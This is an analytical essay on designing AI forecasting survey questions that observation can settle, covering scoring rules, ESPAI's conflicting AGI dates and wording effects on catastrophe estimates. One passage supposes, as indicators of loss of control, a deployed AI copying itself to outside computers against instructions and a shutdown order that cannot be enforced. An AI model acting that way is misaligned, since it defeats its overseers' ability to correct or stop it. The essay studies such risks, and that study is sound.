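# Making AI risk survey questions resolvable by observation

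## What AI surveys ask and what makes an answer checkable

Many commonly quoted figures about the future of artificial intelligence come from surveys. An organization asks AI researchers, economists or experienced forecasters when machines will match people at most kinds of work, or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and publishes the median answer as a date or a percentage. Governments and newspapers use these figures because nobody can measure such things directly. But many of the answers can never be shown to be right or wrong, because the questions are too open to interpretation. Two people could watch the same events for twenty years and still disagree about whether "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, loosely a machine as able as a person in every area) had arrived, or whether "loss of control" had occurred.

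Engineers who estimate the consequences of reactor accidents also depend on expert opinion about things nobody has measured. Decades ago they turned to structured expert judgment, in which an analyst asks experts only for quantities that an observation could settle and takes the answers as probabilities. The analyst also tests the experts on questions whose answers the analyst has or will soon have. Analysts have since used the method for volcanoes, dams, food-borne disease and bank risk. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) counted 45 expert panels and more than 67,000 individual probability distributions from the work of one Dutch university and its partners.

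### Where the numbers come from

The research group AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) several times since 2016, asking people who have published at the leading AI conferences when AI will reach various milestones and how well or badly the long run will go. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 brought together subject experts and superforecasters, who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Participants estimated the chance of catastrophe and extinction from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes, and tried to change each other's minds.

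The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the XPT, has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Every month it asks new questions of computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists (about 340 people at launch), along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, runs a yearly survey in which participants predict, for example, benchmark scores and company revenues at the end of the year. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, anyone can post a probability on an open question and revise it until the question closes.

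Nearly all of AI Digest's questions will have an answer within a year, while most of ESPAI's best-known questions will never have one.

### What a probability means, and how to score one

A respondent who puts a 10% chance on an AI disaster is reporting a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly they expect the event. The figure cannot be a frequency because there is no long run of similar planets in which to count disasters. Cooke (2004), in *The anatomy of the squizzel*, credits the idea of degree of belief to Émile Borel and Frank Ramsey, and its best exposition to the statistician Leonard Savage, who tied belief to choice. Suppose John can choose between two lottery tickets. One pays $10,000 if France wins the next soccer World Cup and $100 otherwise, and the other pays the same sums on the United States. If John chooses the French ticket, his degree of belief in a French win is at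 least as great as in an American one. Savage proved that a person whose choices obey a few axioms of consistency (for instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) behaves as if guided by a unique set of probabilities.

The lottery works only because everybody can tell who won after the final. If a ticket pays "if AGI arrives by 2035", the holder and the issuer may disagree about whether it has arrived, and if a ticket pays on human extinction, nobody will be alive to collect. Bruno de Finetti, another founder of the theory, concluded more generally that probability applies only to events whose truth someone could verify.

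Cooke and Goossens (1999) write in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* that theory alone gives no reason to prefer one consistent person's beliefs to another's. They add that people's degrees of belief change as they make observations and, under the right conditions, converge.

For a yes-or-no event, the expert gives a single probability. For a number, such as next year's spending on data centers, a best guess wouldn't show how unsure the expert is, so analysts usually ask for three quantiles. An economist who answers $150 billion, $250 billion and $600 billion at the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles thinks there is a 5% chance that spending will be below $150 billion, a 50% chance that it will be below $250 billion, and a 5% chance that it will be above $600 billion.

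In forecasting, a question resolves when someone applies its written rules to the record and declares the answer. These rules, called resolution criteria, name the event, the source and the date, and cover awkward cases, such as a source that stops publishing. Once the question resolves, anyone can score the forecast. The best-known score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

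Under this score, someone who believes 70% but reports a probability q expects to score 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which simplifies to 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². That is smallest when q is 0.7, so the best report is the true belief. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and some natural-looking rules lack it. One example, from Cooke and Goossens, is the "direct rule", which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better under this rule, and the same person expects 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1.

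| Reported probability (true belief 70%) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected score under the direct rule (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Under the direct rule a forecaster does best by feigning certainty.

### The rule of observable quantities

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, brought these strands together in his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). The book sets out conditions for using expert opinion scientifically. One of them, empirical control, requires analysts to check experts' numbers against data. This limits which questions analysts can ask, because they can't check an answer that no observation would settle. In their 1999 guide, written for the European Commission after a joint European and American study of reactor accidents, Cooke and Goossens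 make this a golden rule: "Ask for values of observable or potentially observable quantities."

"Potentially" widens the rule to cover experiments that are physically possible but too expensive, too slow or unethical to run. One panel in the reactor study assessed how many people would die of leukemia within forty years of a one-minute exposure to a given dose of radiation. Nobody will run that experiment, but everyone on the panel knew what they would count if somebody did.

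Cooke traces the idea through the philosophy of science, from Ernst Mach's critique of Newton to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who coined the term "operational definition" in 1927. An operational definition ties an abstract term to something a person could do or see. To show why this matters, Cooke describes asking a colleague how many legs a squizzel has. The colleague asked what a squizzel was, and Cooke told him to use his own idea of one. People are in the same position when a survey asks for the year AGI will arrive and leaves them to define the term, but they tend to answer anyway.

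Some practitioners don't treat the rule as binding. *Review of SEE guidelines*, which compares published guidance on structured expert elicitation, lists five guidelines that recommend observable quantities and two that treat them as one option among others.

A practical reason for the rule is that experts who disagree about theory can still estimate the same quantity. The reactor study needed probability distributions for the inputs of two computer codes, COSYMA in Europe and MACCS in the United States. Many of those inputs were only constants in a fitted curve. For example, the codes gave the sideways spread of a radioactive plume at distance x downwind as a·x^b. Asking an expert about a and b assumes that the expert accepts the curve, so the analysts asked how wide the plume would be at several distances. A meteorologist could answer that from field measurements while thinking the formula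 a poor one. Goossens, Harper and colleagues (2000), in *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis*, stress that the experts did not have to believe in the models or even know the codes. Asking about model constants would have gone badly anyway. Cooke and Goossens recall in their 2008 review that even the institutes that built and maintained the models of how radiation moves through soil, plants and animals could not supply anyone able to judge the uncertainty of the models' internal coefficients.

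AI researchers are at least as divided over theory. Someone who thinks larger models will keep improving and someone who expects a plateau share no theory of progress, but both can predict the best system's score on a given test next December.

The rule also keeps arguments about words out of the results. Cooke and Goossens distinguish uncertainty, which an observation removes, from ambiguity, which people remove by agreeing on what they mean. If one researcher gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance and another gives it 70%, they may expect different futures, or they may expect the same future but define AGI differently. Averaging the two numbers mixes both kinds of disagreement. An OECD project ran into this problem when it asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests written for people. Baret, Révai and colleagues report that in a group discussion after the first ratings,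 experts repeatedly said they would now rate differently because they better understood the scope of the task. Research results that other participants mentioned in the meeting may explain some of the change, but part of the disagreement in the first round was about what the question meant.

### The clairvoyance test and five checks

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, devised a simple test that can find ambiguous questions before a survey goes out (Howard 1988, *Decision Analysis*). It uses an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every future fact but cannot guess what people mean. A question passes if the clairvoyant can answer it immediately, and fails if the clairvoyant first has to ask "what do you count as...?"

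"Will AI transform the economy by 2035?" can't be resolved by observation because it doesn't define what counts as transforming the economy. Anyone could resolve "Will the US unemployment rate for December 2035, as first published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, exceed 10%?" by checking the published figure.

Real surveys have no clairvoyant to settle them, so a usable question needs a little more than Howard's test demands. Five checks cover it:

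1. The event has a definition. Someone with all the facts could say yes or no, or read off a number, without first deciding what a word means.
2. A named source will carry the answer, for example a dataset, an official statistic or the published result of a particular test.
3. There is a date by which the event must happen, or on which somebody will read the number.
4. The answer does not rely on what "could" be done.
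5. Someone will be left to observe the result.

The fourth check excludes more questions than it may seem to. ESPAI defines its central milestone, high-level machine intelligence, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. A clairvoyant sees what people will build, buy and measure. If nobody builds the machines, or nobody tries them on every task, nothing the clairvoyant sees will answer the question directly.

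The check here is stricter than the nuclear practice, which accepts experiments that nobody will perform as long as the analyst describes the set-up. Nuclear analysts could allow this because they scored their experts on separate questions with known answers. Without such questions, experts can be scored only on the survey's own questions, and a question that depends on a hypothetical experiment never resolves. A "could" question becomes acceptable if its author specifies a test and someone runs it.

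A question can pass Howard's test and still fail the fifth check. A clairvoyant could answer "Will there be no living humans on January 1, 2100?", and the question has a definition and a date. But if the answer is yes, there will be no forecasters left to score. People who gave the event a low probability can gather evidence each year that they were right, while people who gave it a high probability can never be shown to be right.

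ESPAI's best-known question about catastrophe has more problems. It asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The clairvoyant would have to ask how severe the disempowerment must be, and whether AI has "caused" a disaster if people start a war and fight it with AI weapons. The question names no source for the answer, and its basic version sets no date. If humans went extinct, no one would be left to observe the outcome. The question passes only the fourth check, because it concerns what will happen rather than what might be feasible.

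In the first LEAP waves, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what figure Our World in Data, a widely used statistics site, would report for global private investment in AI by 2030. The site's figure for 2024 was $130 billion. The question includes the source and the date, the answer doesn't depend on what investors could have done, and anyone with an internet connection can look it up. The rules still have to specify whether "by 2030" means the figure for that year or the latest one published before the year ends, and what happens if the site redefines an AI company. Cooke and Goossens accept that no one can remove all ambiguity, and they stop when removing more is not worth the effort.

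### When what matters cannot be observed

The investment question passes the observables rule, but we would learn almost nothing from it about whether AI is dangerous. Critics can fairly object that the rule pushes surveys toward whatever is easy to count. People care about extinction, losing control of their institutions, and machines that outthink them, regardless of how easily these can be measured. A survey that asked only about benchmark scores and revenues could be perfectly scorable and still miss these concerns.

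The standard reply in structured expert judgment is to separate what the analyst wants to know from what the analyst asks. Cooke and Goossens call the first a target variable and the second a query variable. One of the reactor models divided soil into five layers and needed, for each layer, the share of radioactive material that moves to the next in a short interval of time. Nobody can measure those shares directly, so the analysts asked how long it would take for half of the material placed in the top layer at time zero to pass beyond each depth, which an experimenter could measure. They then searched for distributions over the shares that would reproduce the experts' answers, a step they call probabilistic inversion.

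A survey about AI can do the same. If it cannot ask about loss of control itself, it can ask about the earlier signs and consequences, such as a developer reporting that a deployed system copied itself to outside computers against instructions, or a regulator ordering a system shut down and failing to enforce the order.

The strength of this reply depends on how the target is inferred from the query. In the soil case, a set of differential equations linked the two. The experts did not have to believe the equations, but the code's builders had already committed to using them. No comparable model links reported incidents to the end of human control, so that link must also come from judgment, and two forecasters who agree on every observable may still disagree about what the observables imply.

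In their 2008 review, Cooke and Goossens reserve expert judgment for quantities that are out of reach themselves but have related theories and measurements. They note that nobody consults experts about the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, or about the preferences of a god, because nobody has the relevant expertise. Where an analyst cannot find related questions with known answers, they advise a more modest aim, such as a census of what a community of experts thinks. ESPAI is a census of that kind on its most quoted questions. Whether a survey about AI catastrophe could be more than a census depends on how much of the catastrophe leaves observable traces beforehand, and on whether experts agree about what those traces would mean.

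## Questions about when AI will match people

The most quoted date from ESPAI is 2047, the year by which AI researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do everything that people do. Another question in the same survey sounds almost identical but produced the date 2116. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports both dates. The peer-reviewed paper appeared in October 2025, two years after the researchers answered the survey. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. Katja Grace, who has led the survey since 2016, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that the results of that round were "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them by early December 2026.

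### The two wordings

In the survey, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore aspects of tasks for which "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The question about full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same test to jobs, with the same jury exception and the same instruction about feasibility. The milestone is reached when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any job, "machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than people.

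Both questions pass two of the five checks. Every answer includes a date, because it pairs a probability with a year, and people may still be alive to observe the outcome if machines become able to do all the work.

Both questions do worse on definition. A clairvoyant would have to ask how finely to divide work into tasks, whether machines must beat the average worker or the best one, and whose wages to use in the cost comparison. The hardest part to apply is the exception for work where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury. It might also cover priests, nursery teachers and footballers, and each exclusion leaves machines with less to do. FAOL is slightly better defined because official lists of occupations exist. Grace and colleagues used one of them, the American O\*NET list, to sort respondents' guesses about the last job to be automated. Neither question names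 a source that will report the answer, and both concern what machines could do.

### Why a demonstration can settle yes and nothing can settle no

The survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, for which Grace and colleagues defined "feasible" more precisely. A task is feasible if a lab with top-level resources that decided to try "could implement it in less than a year". Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to try.

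One of the 39 tasks is folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. If a lab demonstrates a robot doing this, the answer is yes, but the demonstration shows only the latest date by which the task became feasible. If a lab unveils the robot in December 2028 after eight months of work, the task was feasible by April, and may have been for years before anyone tried. If no lab has demonstrated such a robot by the end of 2028, the answer stays open, because the best-resourced labs may have assigned their engineers to other work. Even if one lab tries for a year and fails, someone can still argue that another lab would have succeeded.

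A yes is also harder to establish for HLMI. Nobody will test machines on every task, so people would have to accept a large sample of tasks as proof. One task that existing machines cannot do is enough to establish a no if the question is about machines that exist, but not if it is about machines that somebody could build. The FAOL question is worded in the second way, and many people will understand "feasibility, not adoption" that way too.

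This asymmetry would distort the scoring of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a probability p that the laundry robot will be feasible by a certain year and, if it is, a probability t that somebody will demonstrate it by then. An analyst who scores only settled questions will score only the yeses. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports a probability q of feasibility then expects a penalty of pt(1 − q)², which is smallest when q is 1, so forecasters would do best to report certainty on every question, whatever they believe.

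The analyst could instead count the lack of a demonstration as a no. The expected penalty is then pt(1 − q)² + (1 − pt)q², which simplifies to pt(1 − pt) + (q − pt)² and is smallest when q equals pt. A forecaster with p at 50% and t at 40% does best by reporting 20%, the probability of a demonstration. That probability is a fine thing to forecast, but it depends on what labs choose to do, which Grace and colleagues told respondents to leave out.

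### What the researchers answered in 2023

AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered them $50 to take part. About 15% (2,778 people) responded. The survey software assigned questions at random, so different groups of researchers estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI; 1,714 usable answers) and full automation of labor (FAOL; 774) would arrive.

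The software also gave each person one of two answer formats for the whole survey. With fixed years, respondents gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last figure was 40 years, a mistake from an earlier round that the team kept for consistency. With fixed probabilities, respondents gave the number of years until the chance of the milestone arriving would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

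Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve that rises over time. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves with two adjustable parameters, to each person's points. They then averaged the curves year by year. The headline date is the year the average reaches 50%.

A curve with two parameters usually cannot pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the data and found some bad fits. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. However, refitting the data with curves that do pass through all three points barely changed the averages.

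The average curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. For FAOL it reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, 69 years after the HLMI date. The 50% date for FAOL was also decades after the one for HLMI in earlier rounds. In 2016, the dates were 2061 for HLMI and 2136 or 2138 for FAOL (the paper gives both figures). In 2022, they were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL.

The answer format mattered as well. Respondents who received fixed years put the 50% date for HLMI 34 years away, while those who received fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047, which was 24 years away at the time, blends the two groups. Since the software chose the format at random, the format itself must have caused the difference. Adamczewski's medians of the raw answers, before any curve-fitting, show both effects:

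| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The median respondent to AI Impacts gave high-level machine intelligence a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years, but put the even-chance date 20 years away when asked for a year instead of a probability.

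Respondents were also split on FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of probabilities close to 0% and another close to 100%. The average curve reaches 50% in 2116, roughly where the two groups balance, so few respondents may have 2116 as their best guess.

### Why the two dates differ

Jobs consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come close. Grace and colleagues therefore find the gap surprising. They say they do not know what explains it, but they mention three differences between the questions that might contribute.

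One possible explanation is that people think of an occupation as more than a list of tasks. A surgeon, for example, also has to win patients' trust and take responsibility when something goes wrong. The survey's dates for single occupations fit this idea. Respondents expected surgeons and AI researchers to be automated later than other respondents expected HLMI, although HLMI includes everything a surgeon does. So the delay appears even when the question is about one occupation rather than all of them.

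A survey by the AI company Anthropic offers a loose parallel. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. The groups and the events differ, and both expectations could be right. Still, people seem readier to believe that AI will be able to achieve a spectacular feat than that it will be able to do their own job.

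Some of the trouble may lie with "every task" instead. VentureBeat, a technology news site, listed the survey's forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, as 27 years. That is three years later than HLMI, and one task cannot come after every task. The difference is small and different people answered, but it suggests that respondents did not take "every" literally. They may have pictured a very capable machine and dated that. (The forecast was far too late: the newsletter Understanding AI (November 2026), in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", reported that Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, with Anthropic's AI model Claude.)

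The questions just before FAOL may also have led respondents to give later dates for it. Respondents first estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated. They then named an existing job that they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated a date for that too. Anyone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably put full automation no earlier than that job. The HLMI group was not asked these questions first.

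The last difference listed is a clause that appeared only in the HLMI question, telling respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Before ESPAI, Müller and Bostrom used the same clause in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked only for years at fixed probabilities, the format that produced earlier dates in ESPAI, and the median answer for a 50% chance was 2040.

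A war or a ban on AI research could delay FAOL, while HLMI respondents had to assume that no such disruption would happen. But that clause probably explains only part of the gap. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve is already above 50%. Suppose the average respondent were a single person who thought of HLMI and FAOL as the same event and gave probability d to a major disruption to science by 2051. Without the clause, this person would put the chance of the event by 2051 at 0.5(1 − d) or more, even if they thought a disruption would always prevent it. For that to be as low as 20%, d would have to be at least 60%. It is hard to believe that AI researchers in 2023 thought such a disruption was more likely than not within 28 years.

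Respondents may also have read adoption into FAOL despite the instruction, though the authors do not list this explanation. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a state of the economy in which nobody works, and respondents could easily imagine professional bodies and voters delaying that for decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organization RAND, where they write that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted the report's text and the researchers checked it, so the mistake is weak evidence about what ESPAI's respondents had in mind.

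The gap does not come from asking different kinds of researchers, because the software assigned the questions at random. It does not come from the answer format either, because FAOL is later in both formats. But the data cannot separate the three differences that Grace and colleagues list, because they always occurred together. The FAOL question asked about occupations, came after the list of jobs and left out the clause, while the HLMI question asked about tasks, had no list and included the clause.

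To separate them, AI Impacts would have to vary each one independently. That would take eight versions of the question, about either tasks or occupations, with or without the clause, and with or without the list of jobs. The 2,488 people who gave dates for HLMI or FAOL in the 2023 survey would have been enough for about 310 per version. Measuring the effect of adoption would take another question, asking when respondents expect machines to have actually replaced the workers.

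AI Impacts has a good reason to leave its questions alone, since it wants to compare one year with another. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that other researchers reworded the HLMI definition for a 2019 survey, so much of their data is not directly comparable. Constant wording does make changes informative. Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, so respondents expected both sooner, whatever they took the terms to mean. One of the eight versions could keep the old wording to preserve the comparison.

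### Does asking in several ways help?

Grace considers the multiple wordings one of the survey's strengths. She explains in the FAQ that the team asks similar questions in different ways to see whether apparently unimportant choices affect the answers, and reports any effect it finds. She also calls experts' inconsistency one of the survey's most serious limitations, and writes that using several framings reduces the problem.

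She is right that the design exposes the problem. A survey that asked only the HLMI question, in one answer format, would have produced a single date without showing that another wording could move it by decades. Many surveys are designed that way, so their readers can't tell how much the answer depends on the wording or format.

Using several framings may also reduce the problem, depending on what the analyst averages. Grace and colleagues combine two answer formats about the same event. If one format pushes people's answers too late and the other too early, the errors will partly cancel, but nobody knows whether this happens. The true figure could lie outside the range of 17 to 34 years, and an average could not show that.

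The 2023 survey paper does not average HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski does, weighting them equally and using medians instead of means, and gets a 50% date of 2073. He argues that readers will remember only one number anyway, and that giving them two lets them pick the one they like. Of 20 publications that cited the survey, he found seven that reported either date, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

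The 2073 forecast is an estimate of when something will happen only if the two questions describe the same event; otherwise it is a forecast for neither. Averaging the dates of the first airplane flight (1903) and the first jet airliner service (1952) gives a year in the late 1920s when neither happened. Adamczewski acknowledges that some people might prefer to call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable", and replies that science always involves combining things that are partly alike. That is true, but a scientist who averages several thermometers knows that they all measure temperature. Nobody has established that respondents were dating the same thing when they answered about HLMI and FAOL. Publishing both dates beside their definitions loses less information, even if most readers remember only one.

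### What people now mean by AGI

Forecasts of AGI have the same problem, and it is often harder to notice because the forecaster may not define the term. Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as "systems capable of performing most economically valuable work at or above human level" in a wide range of fields. The definition in OpenAI's charter is similar but also requires the systems to be "highly autonomous". HLMI is a stricter standard because machines must be able to do every task, and do it more cheaply than people.

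Other people describe the threshold without using the term. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking for tools to slow AI development if necessary. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, commented that the leading labs were "very close" to AI that could exceed "even the best people on almost every metric of intelligence". The Nobel-level discovery in Anthropic's survey is another threshold of this kind. These descriptions give different verdicts on the leading models of late 2026:

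| Threshold | Does physical work count? | Have the leading models met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Able to make a Nobel-level discovery (Sacher and colleagues) | Only if the research needs it | Yes, if proving the Riemann hypothesis counts |
| Better than the best people on almost every metric of intelligence (Zhao) | Apparently not | "Very close" in July, according to Zhao |
| Most economically valuable work, at or above human level (Sarma and colleagues) | Yes, where it is economically valuable | Open to dispute |
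| Every task, better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | Yes | No |

Verdicts on the same AI can differ widely depending on the question. Claude helped prove a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859, which many people would call a Nobel-level discovery. But it cannot install the wiring in a new house, one of ESPAI's 39 tasks, so it is far from HLMI.

Whether current AI models do "most" valuable work, as the definition that Sarma and colleagues use requires, depends on how much weight each kind of work gets and on whether a person must still check the results. The models are strongest at work done on a computer. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that an older version of Claude from November 2025 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. Programmers may find that such a system already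 does much of what they are paid for, while nurses and plumbers may not. Metaculus leaves less room for interpretation by writing specific tests into its AGI questions, including robotics for some of them.

Forecasters who agreed on a definition could still disagree about the date. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing. But if those people were forecasting the same defined event, later observations could show whose forecast was better.

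## Questions about catastrophe and loss of control

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the risk of catastrophe using four wordings. The median answer was 5% for three wordings and 10% for the other. AI Impacts interprets the similar medians as a sign that the finding does not depend on wording. But the full distributions of answers differ in ways they would not if respondents' beliefs were consistent, and respondents may have pictured different catastrophes.

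### Four wordings

Near the end of the survey, each respondent got one of three questions at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and asked about something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general question named "future AI advances" as the cause. The control question named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year question also named "future AI advances" but added the time limit "within the next 100 years".

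Almost everyone had already answered a fourth question, about long-run impact. It required respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five kinds of effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
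| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Long-run impact ("extremely bad") | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Grace and colleagues describe the figures in the last column as the share above 10% in one place and as the share at 10% or more elsewhere. Only the second description fits the control question, because if 51% of people had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.

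The control question should not have drawn the highest answers, because losing control of AI systems is only one way in which AI advances could cause a catastrophe. People could also use AI they fully control to kill on a huge scale. Anyone with consistent beliefs would therefore give the control question a probability no higher than the general one. The software assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs, and the control question's median should have been no higher either. It was twice as high, as it had been in 2022.

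The medians exaggerate the difference because many respondents answered exactly 5% or exactly 10%. Slightly fewer than half gave 10% or more on the general question, so its median was 5%. Slightly more than half did on the control question, so its median was 10%. A shift of about four respondents in a hundred was enough to double the median. The means are a better guide, and they differ by 3.2 percentage points. This is about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

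The two groups' answers may differ because naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy when it leads people to rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Alternatively, the two groups may have judged different events. "What probability do you put on human inability to control" AI causing a catastrophe can be read as taking the inability for granted and asking only what would follow. Someone who reads it that way can consistently give a higher number, because a catastrophe is more likely once people have lost control. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people think aloud while they answered, and the same method would show how often people read the control question this way.

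The answers to the long-run question are inconsistent in the opposite direction. "Extremely bad" outcomes include extinction and presumably permanent disempowerment. The question is also conditional on HLMI existing, which ought to make an AI catastrophe more likely. The answers should therefore be at least as high as those to the general question, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2%. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, three of them neutral or good, which may have reminded them of futures they would not think of when asked for a single probability. Some may also have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad".

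These inconsistencies weaken one of AI Impacts' arguments. Grace reasons that a risk within 100 years, or through one mechanism, cannot exceed the overall risk, so a median of 5% or more on the narrower questions shows that researchers put the overall risk at 5% or more. This inference requires answers that obey the laws of probability, but the question about loss of control drew higher answers than the general one. An answer about a narrower event is therefore not a safe lower limit. Her conclusion still holds because the general question also has a median of 5%.

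Answers can differ much more with a different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from people at a Harvard University event to a slightly reworded version of the general question. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. The paper lists several likely reasons for the difference: the audience had chosen to come, it differed from AI researchers in other ways, the new wording added "unimpeded" in parentheses, people picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and two years of rapid AI progress had passed. Because all of these changed at once, the wording's share of the difference is unknown.

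### What the question bundles together

Even a respondent with perfectly consistent beliefs would have to answer several questions with one number, because the first three wordings combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who answers 5% may think extinction is the main danger, or may think it almost impossible and worry instead that machines will end up in control.

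Grace accepts this criticism in the AI Impacts FAQ. She explains that the team is interested in any scenario that amounts to the end of humanity, including those with survivors, so it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. She says there is some evidence that the share is low. Several respondents described other outcomes in their written comments. She adds that the distinction doesn't matter for many purposes, but that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary, particularly if "extinction" makes people think of different causes.

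Questions about extinction and questions about disempowerment probably make forecasters think of different causes. In the XPT, some forecasters who doubted that AI would cause extinction argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. This is a reasonable argument against extinction but not against disempowerment, since an AI could control the world's industry and armies while leaving remote villages alone.

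In the XPT, the same forecasters gave very different probabilities to AI outcomes of different severity. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and a 2.13% chance, more than five times as high, of causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The tournament did not ask about disempowerment, so it gives no estimate of how much including that outcome would raise the probability.

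Unlike extinction, disempowerment would leave people to observe it, but they could not observe that it was permanent. Suppose that in 2100 AI systems make every important decision and nobody has managed to change this for twenty years. One historian might call that permanent, while another might expect a successful revolt in 2130. The 100-year limit doesn't settle this, because it sets a deadline for when disempowerment must happen but not how long it must last. A question could replace "permanent" with a stated number of years.

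The cause is just as hard to determine. If a terrorist uses an AI model to design a virus, the general question probably covers the deaths because AI advances helped cause them, but the control question probably doesn't because the model did what its user wanted.

The effect of the time limit is the easiest to isolate, because AI Impacts varied the limit without changing the rest of the question. As expected, limiting the question to the next century lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4% and the share of respondents giving at least 10% from 47% to 41%. The small size of these changes suggests that respondents placed most of the risk within a century.

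### Percentages and odds

ESPAI asked for all these probabilities as percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 American college graduates alongside the XPT and found that the response format can greatly change the answers. Asked for a percentage, the median graduate put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample a list of ten probabilities for comparison, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates then filled in the X in "1-in-X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. A probability of 5% is 750,000 times larger than 1 in 15 million. For a population of eight billion, 5%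 means 400 million expected deaths, while 1 in 15 million means about 530.

Small probabilities are awkward to write as percentages. Few people would think to write 1 in 15 million as 0.0000067%. Whole numbers from 1 to 10 look small on a scale that ends at 100, so someone who feels that extinction is very unlikely may choose one of them. The odds format makes tiny probabilities easy to write, but it also seems to have influenced the answers. The median was close to the 1 in 10 million odds of a newborn becoming president, as if respondents had looked for an event that felt equally unlikely. Probably few of the graduates had a definite number in mind before either survey.

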